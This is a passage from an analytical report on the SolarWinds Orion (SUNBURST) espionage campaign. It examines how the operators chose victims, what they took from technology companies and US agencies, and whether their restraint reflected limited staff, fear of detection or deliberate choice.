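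The Wincore case suggests that the operators either lacked the customer data or did not use it consistently. A billing record would probably have shown them that Wincore was a window manufacturer. But they might have had the data and failed to match the query to a customer, because the query could have come through an internet provider's DNS server. One error also does not show how they identified the other selected networks.

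The operators may also have seen little need to check a recognisable name before selecting a server. After selecting one, they could use a SUNBURST command to collect the computer's name, user name, network settings and hardware address. If the result was disappointing, they could return the backdoor to its passive state or shut it down. A recognisable name was enough for a first guess because a wrong guess did them little harm, although each extra connection gave defenders another chance to notice something. Even careful operators could therefore have selected a window manufacturer.

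### What happened after selection

The flag does not prove that the operators broke into the rest of the network or stole anything, since they could select a server just to examine it. Kaspersky's researchers were fairly certain that the two organisations they had identified had interested the attackers, but could not be sure that any further malicious activity had followed.

DNS records for the attackers' first domain can't settle how victims were chosen, because the operators moved each selected server to other domains. DomainTools' *Change in Perspective on the Utility of SUNBURST-Related Network Indicators* (2021) divides the attackers' infrastructure into three levels. At the first, all infected servers contacted avsvmcloud.com. At the second, several victims could share a server. At the third, Cobalt Strike contacted separate domains. An outsider who had never seen one of these third-level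 domains would not know which records to search for.

An organisation without a flag may still have been compromised. The collectors may have missed the relevant query, and CISA had evidence that the intruders did not always enter through Orion. Eckels and colleagues warned that an organisation whose backdoor had been disabled may also have been compromised. Investigators needed evidence from inside a selected network to establish what the operators did there.

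## Who was chosen and what was taken

Most public evidence from inside the selected networks comes from the victims. Several technology companies described their own intrusions, while the US government released totals but said very little about what its agencies had lost. These accounts are the best available guide to what the operators wanted, although every victim had reasons to disclose as little as possible.

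### What the victim counts refer to

Published totals range from a few dozen to about 33,000, mainly because people counted different things. The lowest comes from Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020), a post by the company's president, Brad Smith, written four days after FireEye disclosed the backdoor.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 | Orion customers that the company notified |
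| Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 | Customers that downloaded an affected version |
| More than 16,000 | White House, April 2021 | Computer systems that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted |
| More than 40 | Microsoft, December 2020 | Microsoft customers that the attackers had singled out and compromised further |
| 9 agencies and about 100 companies | White House, February 2021 | Organisations known to be compromised |
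| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, May 2021 | Customers hacked through SUNBURST |

SolarWinds notified 33,000 Orion customers with active maintenance contracts, including organisations that never took a tainted update. At most 18,000 organisations were exposed, and SolarWinds later complained that news reports had presented this upper limit as the number of customers hacked. The White House did not explain how it arrived at its figure of 16,000 systems. One organisation can run several Orion servers, so that figure does not correct the count of 18,000 customers.

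The two totals near 100 count different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. SolarWinds estimated how many of its customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser who gave the February total of 109 victims, did not say that the attackers had entered all of them through Orion. In January, Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, had told the Wall Street Journal that close to 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If the same share applied to Neuberger's total, about 76 victims would have had a connection, which is compatible with SolarWinds' estimate. This calculation is rough because investigators were still finding victims, and Neuberger thought there might be more. SolarWinds' total could also include customers missing from hers, if the attackers had looked at one server and gone no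 further.

Malwarebytes, a security company that did not use Orion, reported in January 2021 that the same attackers had read some of its internal email by abusing an application with access to its Microsoft 365 accounts.

Officials and executives described the operation as both indiscriminate and focused. Neuberger spoke of a "broad and indiscriminate effort" to compromise the software. Smith called the operation a "mass indiscriminate global assault" on the technology supply chain in a January speech covered by CRN's *Microsoft President Brad Smith* (2021). A month earlier, he had written that the attackers appeared to have chosen among the exposed customers in a "narrower and more focused fashion". Both descriptions can be right, because "indiscriminate" fits the tainted update and "focused" fits the manual work that followed.

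### Which sectors the victims came from

Microsoft also sorted its 40 or so affected customers by sector. According to CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers*, 44% were in information technology, which included software companies, security companies, and suppliers of IT services and equipment. Government bodies made up 18%, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations another 18%, and government contractors 9%. About 80% of the customers were in the United States, and the rest were in Canada, Mexico, Belgium, Spain, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

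In a group this small, 44% is about 18 companies. Microsoft compiled the list within days of the disclosure and could see only customers that used its products, so the proportions might have changed as more victims were identified.

The breakdown also does not give the share of technology companies among all the organisations that installed the tainted update. If two in five of them were technology companies, operators choosing at random would have produced roughly the same result. The 18% figure for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations is stronger evidence of deliberate selection. These groups are unlikely to have made up close to 18% of the users of a commercial network management product, and a foreign intelligence service has obvious reasons to read the email of people who advise governments. The American majority is weaker evidence, since SolarWinds is an American company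 with many American customers.

Neuberger described the victims similarly a few weeks later, saying that many of the affected companies were technology companies, including some whose products could help the attackers launch further intrusions.

### Technology companies as targets and routes

An intelligence service might break into a technology company to take something it holds, such as source code or correspondence, or to reach its customers. The operators used SolarWinds to reach everyone who received the backdoor, although they may also have wanted some of the company's property. SolarWinds believes they moved files containing source code for Orion and other products, but it could not recover the contents.

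A company that is attacked for its own information can estimate its exposure from what it owns, but one that is used as a route to its customers has to consider what they own, which it may not know.

#### FireEye

FireEye was the first victim to come forward. On 8 December 2020, five days before it disclosed the Orion backdoor, it announced that attackers had stolen its red team tools, the programs it used to imitate real attackers when testing customers' defences. In its statement, carried by HSToday, FireEye said none of the tools contained zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws unknown to a product's maker. It also released more than 300 countermeasures to help other organisations detect or block the tools. FireEye did not know whether the attackers intended to use the tools or publish them.

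FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the attackers had also looked for information about certain government customers, according to Fortune (2020). He had seen no evidence that they had taken data from the main systems where the company stored customer information.

The attackers entered FireEye's network through an update that thousands of other organisations had also received. Mandia's statement at the time that they had "tailored their world-class capabilities specifically to target and attack FireEye" therefore fits their later conduct better than their means of entry. *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, published by Urgent Communications, reports that Mandia told senators the attackers had been in the network for several months but were active only occasionally. They might work for three hours one day, stay away for a week and return for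 another couple of hours.

FireEye looks mainly like a target. The operators took its tools, and it reported no attempt to tamper with its products or use them to enter customers' networks. The operators' search for information about its government customers is harder to classify. A security company's files may describe weaknesses and past intrusions in a client's network. An intelligence service could want such files for their own sake, perhaps to learn whether anyone had noticed its other operations, or as a guide to breaking into the client.

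The stolen tools were probably not the main target, because operators who had built SUNBURST and SUNSPOT had little need for attack tools that included no zero-day exploits. They might have wanted to know what FireEye taught its customers to look for, or to use tools that investigators would associate with someone else. No published evidence supports either explanation.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft (2021) reported at the end of its internal investigation that the attackers first viewed a file in one of its source code repositories in late November 2020. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they ran a search and opened only a few files. They went further in a small number, and in some cases downloaded source code. These repositories contained code for parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform), Exchange (its email product) and Intune (which companies use to manage employees' computers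 and phones). The Azure code included security and identity components.

Microsoft inferred from the attackers' search terms that they were looking for passwords and keys that programmers sometimes leave in code by mistake. It checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no working credentials for its live systems. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached those systems or customer data, or had used Microsoft's systems to attack others.

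The search for secrets suggests that the operators saw Microsoft at least partly as a route into other systems, because a password has almost no intelligence value except as a means of access. Those systems could have been elsewhere within Microsoft rather than on a customer's network. The source code is more ambiguous evidence. A rival company might want it as intellectual property, but an intelligence service could study it for flaws in products that governments use worldwide.

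Microsoft secured the affected accounts in December, but the attackers kept trying to get back in until early January 2021. The operation was already public by then, so they had little to lose by trying. Their persistence still suggests that they valued Microsoft more than they would have valued an incidental victim.

#### Mimecast

The operators plainly used Mimecast, which sells email security and archiving services, as a route to its customers. Some of its products connect to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts and prove their identity with a certificate that Mimecast issues. In January 2021 Microsoft told the company that an attacker had obtained such a certificate and used it to connect to the accounts of some customers, whose number Mimecast (2021) put in the low single digits. The company had said earlier that about a tenth of its customers used this type of connection. As far as Microsoft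 and Mimecast could tell, the operators tried only a handful of the thousands of organisations they could have tried.

Mimecast and its hired investigators from Mandiant traced the intrusion to SUNBURST. The operators had moved from the Orion server to a small group of Windows servers in the part of the network that ran Mimecast's services. There they queried, and may have extracted, encrypted credentials that customers in the United States and the United Kingdom had created to link Mimecast to their email and directory systems. They also obtained some email addresses and other contact details, and downloaded a limited number of source code repositories.

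Mimecast reported no evidence that the attackers had read customers' email or archives. It also checked the software it distributed to customers and found that nobody had tampered with the build process. It considered the stolen code too incomplete to build or run any part of its service.

Nearly everything the operators took from Mimecast could have helped them enter customers' systems, and they apparently left the stored email alone. That email would have been very valuable to an intelligence service, so Mimecast may have been lucky, or the operators may have been unable to reach the archives from the servers they controlled. The operators used one vendor, SolarWinds, to reach another, Mimecast, and then used Mimecast to reach a few of its customers, choosing narrowly at each step.

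#### Attempts that reportedly failed

The attackers also tried to use a Microsoft reseller as a route to one of its customers, CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike disclosed that they had tried to breach it through the reseller's Azure account but failed. Their motive is unknown. CrowdStrike is a security company like FireEye, so they might have wanted its knowledge of other intrusions or access to its own customers.

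Other companies found SUNBURST and reported little harm. The networking company Cisco said it had found the tainted software in a few laboratory environments and on a limited number of employees' computers, and knew of no effect on its products. Yet the decoded DNS queries show that the operators selected a server on a Cisco network in August 2020. Both accounts could be true if the operators examined the server and found only a laboratory, or if Cisco lacked the records to see what else they had done.

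Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, reported that its own software blocked an attempt to install Cobalt Strike on one of its Orion servers and that it lost no data. The operators were clearly interested in the company, because Cobalt Strike was the tool they used for manual work. But the attempt did not get far enough to show whether they wanted the company's own information or a way to its customers. The same is true of Cisco. Any inference that the two companies were targeted as routes to their customers rests on the fact that both make equipment that protects or carries other organisations' traffic, not on anything the operators did.

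### What the SEC settlements added

In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies with misleading investors about intrusions by the attackers likely behind the Orion compromise. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the SEC's press release, which lists civil penalties of $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

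Unisys, which provides IT services to businesses and governments, described its risks from cyberattacks as hypothetical even though, according to the SEC, it knew of two SolarWinds-related intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. The SEC also charged Unisys with inadequate disclosure controls, the procedures for reporting such events to the people who decide what to tell investors.

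Avaya, which makes telephone and other communications systems, told investors that the attackers had accessed a limited number of its email messages. The SEC found that Avaya knew the attackers had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

These two cases add to the evidence that the operators treated some technology companies as targets in their own right, collecting email and documents much as they did from government agencies. But the SEC did not publish the contents, and an IT supplier's files can include customers' network diagrams and passwords. Nobody outside the companies can therefore rule out that the operators wanted the files to reach other organizations.

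The SEC objected that Mimecast's otherwise fairly detailed disclosures left out the nature of the code the attackers took and the number of encrypted credentials they accessed. Mimecast's March 2021 account therefore gives a fair idea of how the attackers worked but may understate how much they obtained. If they obtained many customer credentials, that would strengthen the case that Mimecast was a route to its customers.

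Check Point, an Israeli security company, knew of the intrusion but had described cyber risks to investors only in generic terms. In a December 2023 filing, as reported by TipRanks (2023), it said that the attackers had gained access to a limited testing environment. It denied that they had reached customer information, sensitive data, code or any other company asset, and it considered the incident immaterial. The settlement shows that Check Point left the intrusion out of its disclosures, but it does not show that the intrusion did serious damage.

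Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements and argued that the omitted details were immaterial to investors. They may have been right about securities law, but a detail that doesn't affect a share price can still be important evidence of what an intelligence service wanted. Because companies write their filings for investors, they may leave such details out.

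### What the federal agencies lost

The US government has said much less about its own losses. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported in February 2021 that the Treasury and Justice departments had acknowledged breaches, but that officials had not released the full list of breached agencies. Axios' *Microsoft president* (2020) also named the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. The attackers breached Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, according to Channel Futures' *Microsoft Joins List of Victims of Massive SolarWinds Hack*. They also breached the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department.

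Most of the known losses were of email. After a briefing in December 2020, Senator Ron Wyden said that the attackers had compromised dozens of Treasury email accounts and had entered systems used by the department's most senior officials. The Justice Department first estimated that they might have accessed about 3% of its Microsoft 365 mailboxes. In July 2021 it said that they had compromised at least one account in each of 27 US attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes. In the four New York offices, they had accessed the accounts of at least 80% of employees. The department believed that the attackers had access from 7 May to 27 December 2020, and that the compromised data included all messages and attachments in the accounts during that time.

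In October 2021, Reuters published the most specific account of what the stolen information was about. People involved in the investigation said the attackers had obtained information about counterintelligence investigations, US policy on sanctions against Russians and the US response to COVID-19. These people were anonymous and the government has not published the documents, but the topics match the work of the agencies known to be affected. For example, the Treasury administers sanctions and the Justice Department prosecutes foreign spies.

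Accounts of how the attackers searched also point to espionage. CyberScoop reported that FireEye based its conclusion that Russia was responsible partly on the attackers' careful data collection and specific keyword searches. The Associated Press' *Tech firms say there's little doubt Russia behind major hack* (2021), a report on the Senate hearing at which Mandia testified, describes the attackers as taking specific emails and documents. Someone who planned only to disrupt a department would have had little reason to read its correspondence so selectively.

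The New York figure fits the picture of precise targeting less well. Attackers who could read four-fifths of the accounts in an office may have copied everything and sorted it later. They could have been selective about organisations but much less selective about what they took once inside. However, access to an account does not prove that they read or copied all of its contents.

Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network were "likely to be compromised", given the techniques the attackers used. This was a presumption, and the safe one for an agency deciding which secrets to treat as lost. Fox reported it as "complete access" to the files and email of nine agencies and about 100 companies. Nobody has published evidence of access that extensive at most of them.

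Neuberger said that several of the agencies were of high interest to foreign intelligence, and she called this "certainly one goal" of the operation. She also worried that the attackers could use their access to cause disruption, and in February she had not ruled out that they had deleted or altered data. The government has not since reported that they did.

### How far to trust the victims' accounts

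Several victims revised their accounts, and the later versions described more harm. On 17 December 2020 Microsoft said only that it had found and removed the tainted software and had no evidence of access to live services or customer data. Two weeks later it disclosed that the attackers had viewed source code, and in February that they had downloaded some. Mimecast reported the stolen certificate in January, the risk to customers' credentials after further investigation, and the stolen source code in March. The Justice Department first gave a single percentage, then later reported the near-total compromise of four important offices. Investigators usually learn more as they work, so the revisions do not show that anyone was hiding the truth. But they are a reason for caution about companies that never updated their early statements.

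A victim's report of "no evidence" of theft may mean only that it had few records to search. The operators turned off event logging before intensive work, and at FireEye they were active for only a few hours at a time. They also selected many of their victims in May and June, but most investigations began in December. An organisation that kept its logs for three months would have had none from the first weeks of the intrusion. Even well-funded investigations left gaps; Mimecast, for example, could not say for certain whether the attackers had extracted the credentials they queried.

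Legal restrictions kept even the people responding to the attack from sharing some information with each other. Smith complained that federal contracts barred Microsoft from telling one part of the government that attackers had entered another. Neuberger said that companies also faced legal barriers and disincentives to sharing what they knew with the government. Victims risked being sued and losing customers, so their lawyers had good reason to prefer short, general statements.

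The companies that published accounts are also unrepresentative. Most of the 100 or so companies in Neuberger's total have never described what happened to them. Security companies had customers who expected an explanation, and publicly traded companies had to consider their duties to investors. Think tanks and privately owned businesses faced less of either pressure. Technology companies are therefore prominent in the public record partly because they were under more pressure to speak, although Microsoft's sector figures suggest that they would be prominent in a complete list too.

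Despite these weaknesses, a company's admissions are fairly reliable, because it has little to gain by inventing a theft of its own source code. Its denials deserve less weight, especially those about intrusions that lasted for months.

The same weaknesses make it difficult to say whether the operators saw technology companies more often as targets or as routes to their customers. When attackers use a vendor to enter a customer's systems, the customer or another company may notice, as Microsoft did with Mimecast's certificate. If they copy a vendor's documents, only the vendor is likely to find out, and it may never do so. This would make routes look more common than they were. But a vendor also has more reason to play down an attack on its customers than the loss of some internal email, which would make routes look less common.

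## Why most infected organisations were left alone

Up to 18,000 organisations downloaded the backdoor, but the operators worked by hand in only about a hundred networks. Many of the other organisations probably held nothing that a foreign intelligence service wanted. But much of the US federal government used Orion, and officials reported intrusions at only nine agencies, so the operators may well have passed over some networks that would have interested them.

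Three explanations are plausible. The operators may have had too few people to exploit more networks. They may have feared that more activity would expose the whole operation. Or they may have wanted to spare bystanders or avoid provoking the United States. All three explanations predict a small number of victims, so that number alone can't show which is right, but their other predictions differ.

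| Explanation | Backdoors the operators don't need | Victims they avoid | Effect of more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited labour | Leave them waiting | Those of low value | Many more victims |
| Fear of exposure | Shut them down | Those most likely to notice | Few more victims |
| Deliberate restraint | Shut them down | Those where an accident could hurt the public | Few more victims |

### Limited labour

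Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, has tried to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he distinguished attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as a spam campaign, attacking twice as many targets costs much less than twice as much. A non-scalable attack requires effort for each target, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

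Targeted attacks reach far fewer people than mass attacks. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. At minimum wage, that sum would pay for an hour's work on each of only 386 targets. A better success rate would not make up the difference. Herley cited an experiment in which personalised phishing messages fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%. That is a 4.5-fold improvement, but the shortfall in reach might be 100,000-fold. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims worth far more than average. Such victims exist only if value is concentrated in a few targets, and the attacker can find them only if their value is visible from outside.

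The Orion operation began as a scalable attack, with the tainted update, and became non-scalable once the operators started working by hand. Advance-fee scams follow the same sequence. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that scammers email huge numbers of people and then have to work individually on those who reply.

Mandia's account of the operators' short weekly visits to FireEye's network allows a rough guess at the hours they spent on each victim, which nobody has published. At 2.5 hours a week per victim, 100 victims would have kept about six people busy full-time, and 18,000 would have required more than 1,100. The real numbers would be higher, because preparing tools and reading stolen documents also take time.

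The operators also had to decide which organisations were worth the effort. Herley treats this as a classification problem, in which the attacker sees a few clues about each potential victim and has to guess which are worthwhile. If only a small share d of targets is worthwhile and the attacker needs a share T of attacks to succeed, the clues must be about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the ratio is about 500, which few real clues reach.

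The Orion operators faced an easier problem. If 100 of the 18,000 exposed organisations were worth the effort, and the operators would accept one good victim for every ten they selected, they needed clues only about 18 times as common among those 100 as among all 18,000. A recognisable network name could easily meet that standard, though one like "los.local" could not. SUNBURST also sent the names automatically, so the operators could collect them with almost no effort.

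Herley suggested that defenders could make the attacker's problem harder by creating phantom targets that look valuable. The networks called "nsanet.local" and "WincoreWindows.local" may have been accidental examples.

Herley wrote only about criminals who attack for money. An intelligence service doesn't need to make a profit, so the SVR could spend months on one ministry's email without earning anything. But its staff still had limited time, and working on a window manufacturer would have left less of it for the US Treasury. Herley's argument therefore explains why the operators would rank their potential victims, but not why they stopped at about a hundred or permanently shut down some backdoors. A dormant backdoor required no work, and a short-staffed team could have returned to it later.

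### Fear of exposure

Every network the operators entered gave another group of defenders a chance to find them. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zürich, has built a general theory of cyber operations around this problem. His 2021 paper *The Subversive Trilemma* argues that hacking is a form of subversion because it secretly exploits flaws in someone else's system. A victim who discovers the operation can usually end it by deleting the malware and repairing the flaw.

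According to Maschmeyer, the need for secrecy forces attackers to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation has an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control is the attackers' command over both the systems they have entered and the consequences. Attackers who hurry have less time to study a system and make more mistakes. Affecting more systems increases the risk of being noticed. More control usually requires a slower operation with fewer targets.

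Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. NotPetya and BadRabbit, two programs from 2017 that encrypted victims' data, show the trade-off most clearly because they shared most of their code. NotPetya took six months to develop, spread automatically and caused damage far beyond Ukraine. BadRabbit took twelve months, did not spread on its own and caused no significant collateral damage, but it reached only about 200 targets and achieved little.

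The theory covers operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems, and Maschmeyer explicitly left out the collection of information. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, thought this too narrow. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022), he argued that spies and thieves face the same trade-offs, and that secrecy should count as a fourth variable. He cited the Orion operators as attackers who gave up speed to get as much secrecy as possible. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that all subversion needs secrecy to work, so attackers can't trade it away like speed. He still considered the Orion compromise outside the theory's scope, but agreed that its operators had the same need to avoid discovery. Both therefore accept that more victims bring more risk.

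#### A calculation with assumed numbers

Neither author estimated how quickly the risk grows. If each of N exploited organisations has an independent 0.1% chance every month of revealing the whole operation, the chance that the operation stays undetected for t months is 0.999 raised to the power N × t. Here t is about seven, because manual work started in May 2020 and the operation was discovered in December.

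| Exploited organisations | Chance of one month undetected | Chance of seven months undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 18,000 | About 1 in 66 million | Effectively none |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody outside the SVR knows what risk of detection the operators expected. At a tenth of that rate, they could have exploited 1,000 organisations with the same 50% chance of staying undetected for seven months. If they had exploited all 18,000, they would still have had only about a one-in-six chance of staying undetected for a month.

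Under the same assumptions, the operators get an average of about 1,000 organisation-months of access before discovery, whether they exploit 100 organisations for ten months or 1,000 for one. A service that wanted to copy existing files and leave might prefer more victims, while one that wanted to read officials' correspondence as they wrote it would prefer fewer victims and more time. In either case, exploiting an organisation of little interest would leave less access for better targets, so fear of exposure gives the operators a reason to be selective even if they have plenty of staff.

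#### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes every victim is equally likely to reveal the operation, but well-defended organisations are more likely to notice an intruder. A security company with a 5% monthly chance of detecting the intrusion would add as much risk as about 50 ordinary victims. If five of the 100 victims were such companies, the chance of seven undetected months would fall from 50% to about 9%. The operators still targeted several security companies, including FireEye, which eventually exposed them.

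The victims' chances of detecting an attack are also linked. Many organisations use the same security products and share what they find, so they tend to detect an attack together or miss it together. This can make a large operation safer than the table suggests. Suppose the operators think there is an even chance that no defender can detect their methods, and an even chance that each victim has a 0.2% chance of detecting them each month. The average monthly chance is still 0.1%, but the operation has about a 50% chance of going undetected for seven months with 1,000 victims, compared with 62% with 100. Operators who believed this would have had much less reason to keep the number of victims down.

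The table also omits organisations where the backdoor only waited for instructions. It still sent DNS queries, which someone might have investigated. Even if each of 18,000 organisations had only a one-in-100,000 chance per month of exposing the operation, the chance of it going undetected for seven months would be 28%, without counting any risk from exploitation. This risk, unlike limited labour, gave the operators a reason to shut down backdoors they didn't need.

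#### Signs that the operators worried about discovery

In 2014 and 2015, SVR hackers used deceptive emails to enter unclassified networks at the State Department, the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike who investigated those intrusions, said defenders soon found the hackers and threw them out, and he believed this had driven them to enter through suppliers. His comments appeared in *Biden administration to sanction Russia for SolarWinds hacks* (2021), a Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News. In the same story, an unnamed US official assumed that the operators had targeted "very few accounts in each individual agency" and limited what they copied to avoid detection.

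The official's description does not fit every victim, since the operators had access to at least 80% of employees' accounts in the New York offices of the US attorneys. They also targeted security companies, which shows that they were not simply minimising risk. They seem to have accepted a higher chance of discovery when they expected a victim to be valuable enough. The shutdowns suggest that they would not accept even a small chance of discovery for the other victims.

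### Deliberate restraint and the Exchange comparison

Several American specialists argued in 2021 that the operators had behaved more responsibly than their reputation suggested. They compared the Orion compromise with a Chinese operation that became public a few months later, in which hackers broke into organisations running Microsoft's Exchange email server software.

The Exchange hackers began with a small number of victims and used flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Alperovitch and Ward (2021), in *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, reported that the hackers changed their approach in late February 2021, after China learned that Microsoft was about to patch the flaws. They scanned almost the whole internet for vulnerable servers and broke into every one they could find. On these servers they left web shells, small scripts that let someone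 control the machine remotely. Microsoft's patch did not remove these scripts, and many of them had weak passwords or none, so criminals could use them too.

Alperovitch and Ward considered the Orion operation "highly targeted and even quite responsible" by comparison. They wanted the United States to respond much as it does to human spies, with arrests, expulsions and diplomatic protests. They argued that a harsher response would remove other countries' incentive to be equally careful.

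Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work reached a similar judgement in *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), calling the Orion compromise "somewhat responsible hacking within the bounds of acceptable state action". They doubted that governments would honour a ban on compromising suppliers, because no country wants to give up such a useful method while its rivals keep it. They instead proposed narrower rules about technique. Attackers should test their tools before using them, choose targets individually, limit automatic spreading and keep a way to stop it, and prevent criminals from taking over their backdoors. They should also avoid using sensitive devices, such as medical equipment, to reach other systems.

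The Orion operators met several of these standards. They tested their method in 2019, and SUNBURST checked its surroundings before acting, did not copy itself to other machines and had a permanent off switch. But each of these precautions also made discovery less likely. A backdoor that crashes servers or spreads without limit attracts attention, so even a spy indifferent to bystanders would want to prevent both. Alperovitch and Ward thought the operators had probably acted for stealth and not "out of the goodness of their hearts".

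This weakens their argument about incentives. If the operators limited their victims to avoid detection, they had a reason to do so however severely the United States punished them. A harsh response would discourage such restraint only if the SVR had limited itself at least partly to avoid that response.

The evidence that the operators showed restraint is also weaker than some proponents of that view suggested. Alperovitch and Ward wrote that the operators had sent a shutdown instruction to 99% of potential victims, and Adams and colleagues wrote that they had disabled almost all of their backdoors without using them. The public DNS records show that the operators passed over nearly all of their victims, perhaps 99.5% of installed backdoors, but the records contain only a few shutdown instructions from before the discovery. FireEye's analysts made the narrower claim that the operators had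 shut down the backdoor at most of the organisations they had finished with or did not want.

The Exchange operation also offers evidence about fear of exposure. Maschmeyer gave a different account of why the hackers changed their approach: the security company Volexity had detected them and published details of their methods. In both accounts, the hackers started small and attacked indiscriminately once they expected to lose their access. Secrecy no longer had much value to them, so they had little reason to limit the number of victims. The behaviour of another country's hackers can't establish the SVR's motives, but it shows that an espionage group's apparent restraint can end once it no longer hopes to stay hidden.

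### Ordinary espionage or something worse

Within days of the discovery, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith objected to the American outrage in The Dispatch's *Self-Delusion on the Russia Hack*. He argued that the United States had "no principled basis to complain" because it too broke into foreign government networks on a huge scale. He wrote that peacetime espionage between governments violates neither international law nor accepted norms, and that the Obama administration had not retaliated for the SVR's intrusions of 2014 and 2015. He suggested exploring mutual restraint, in which each side would give up some activities in the other's networks.

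Goldsmith's argument depends on the operation's purpose and would apply even if the operators had exploited thousands of organisations. Alperovitch and Ward judged the operation mainly by how carefully the operators carried it out. A reader could accept Goldsmith's view of the law and still consider the Exchange operation reckless.

The US government took a different position in public. Neuberger had called the effort to compromise Orion "broad and indiscriminate", and in April 2021 a reporter asked officials why it deserved sanctions when the United States and its allies also spied through computer networks. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), they answered that the compromise was very broad, that the attackers could move from espionage to disruption "at the blink of an eye", and that the victims, mostly private, had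 to bear unusually high costs.

Officials disagreed among themselves. The Anchorage Daily News story reports that some privately called the operation "discriminate", because the operators had chosen their targets and disabled the backdoor elsewhere. It also explains that publicly calling the operation indiscriminate and potentially disruptive allowed the administration to punish Russia without condemning the espionage that the United States conducts. The administration therefore had a political reason to emphasise how widely the backdoor had spread, although this does not make its concerns false. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack*, a law firm's note to clients, interprets the response as an attempt to create a new norm.

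Such a norm would be difficult for the United States to follow. Fortune (2021) quoted the journalist Andy Greenberg's view that American spies also break any rule that would justify retaliation. Alperovitch and Ward gave the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970. For decades American intelligence read messages that foreign governments had encrypted with the company's weakened products. Both cases involved the abuse of a trusted supplier, but Crypto AG sold its machines to foreign militaries and diplomats, who are usual targets of espionage, while most of the organisations exposed through Orion were not such targets.

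#### How real the risk of disruption was

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, agreed that the operation was espionage but shared the government's worry. He wrote in *Russia’s SolarWinds Attack* that espionage and attacks begin with the same intrusion and that "the difference is only a few keystrokes". Adams and colleagues likewise wrote that defenders often can't tell a spy from a saboteur until the intruder starts copying or destroying files. SUNBURST could delete files and restart machines, so the danger existed on any network where the backdoor still worked.

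The operators had less ability to disrupt the 16,000 systems that the White House mentioned. Waiting backdoors checked in at different times, and the operators had to move each one to a second server before giving it detailed commands. They could have automated these steps, but disrupting every system at once would still have required preparation. The phrase "the blink of an eye" applies to networks where they were already active.

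The shutdowns are evidence against a plan for mass disruption. Operators planning that would have kept every backdoor, especially in banks and other organisations whose failure would cause public alarm. Truesec's records suggest that the operators permanently disabled the backdoor at several banks. They could still have been preparing to disrupt a few important networks. The nine federal agencies compromised included the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Anchorage Daily News, but the operators reportedly breached no operational systems there and took only unclassified data.

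The SVR would also have lost its access if it had disrupted the infected systems. Healey imagined the operators restarting all of them at once, just after a speech by President Putin warning the United States to back down. Maschmeyer doubted that such a gesture would often be worth more than the intelligence the SVR would lose by making it. His argument is convincing for peacetime, but in a war the SVR might value disruption more, and it could then use access it had gained for espionage to cause it.

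The burden on the victims is the government's best argument, because it doesn't depend on what the operators might have done later. The operators spied on about a hundred organisations, but thousands that they never selected still had to disconnect Orion, search their networks and sometimes rebuild them. Organisations had to do this even if the operators had shut down the backdoor, because FireEye's analysts had warned that the operators might have used a backdoor before disabling it. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the Washington Post that customers might also come to distrust software updates, which they need to repair security flaws.

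The operators therefore exploited only a small share of the organisations they infected. Their known activity inside the networks they chose was ordinary espionage, and the White House called the operation a "broad-scope cyber espionage campaign" when it announced the sanctions. Their means of access was less ordinary, because it used a product that thousands of uninvolved organisations relied on and left those organisations to pay for the cleanup.

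### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The shutdowns are the best evidence that limited labour was not the only explanation. The operators had a finite staff, but they could have exploited far more organisations by working less carefully. The Exchange hackers used automation to enter tens of thousands of networks within days. The Orion operators needed so much time for each victim largely because they took precautions to stay hidden. Their shortage of labour therefore resulted partly from their concern about exposure, and nobody can say how many victims they would have chosen if only one of these limits had applied.

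Fear of exposure and deliberate restraint are hard to tell apart because either could explain the shutdowns, the narrow selection and the absence of known damage. Better evidence of restraint would be proof that the operators left alone a valuable victim they could have exploited safely, or an internal order that put certain organisations off limits, but neither has become public.

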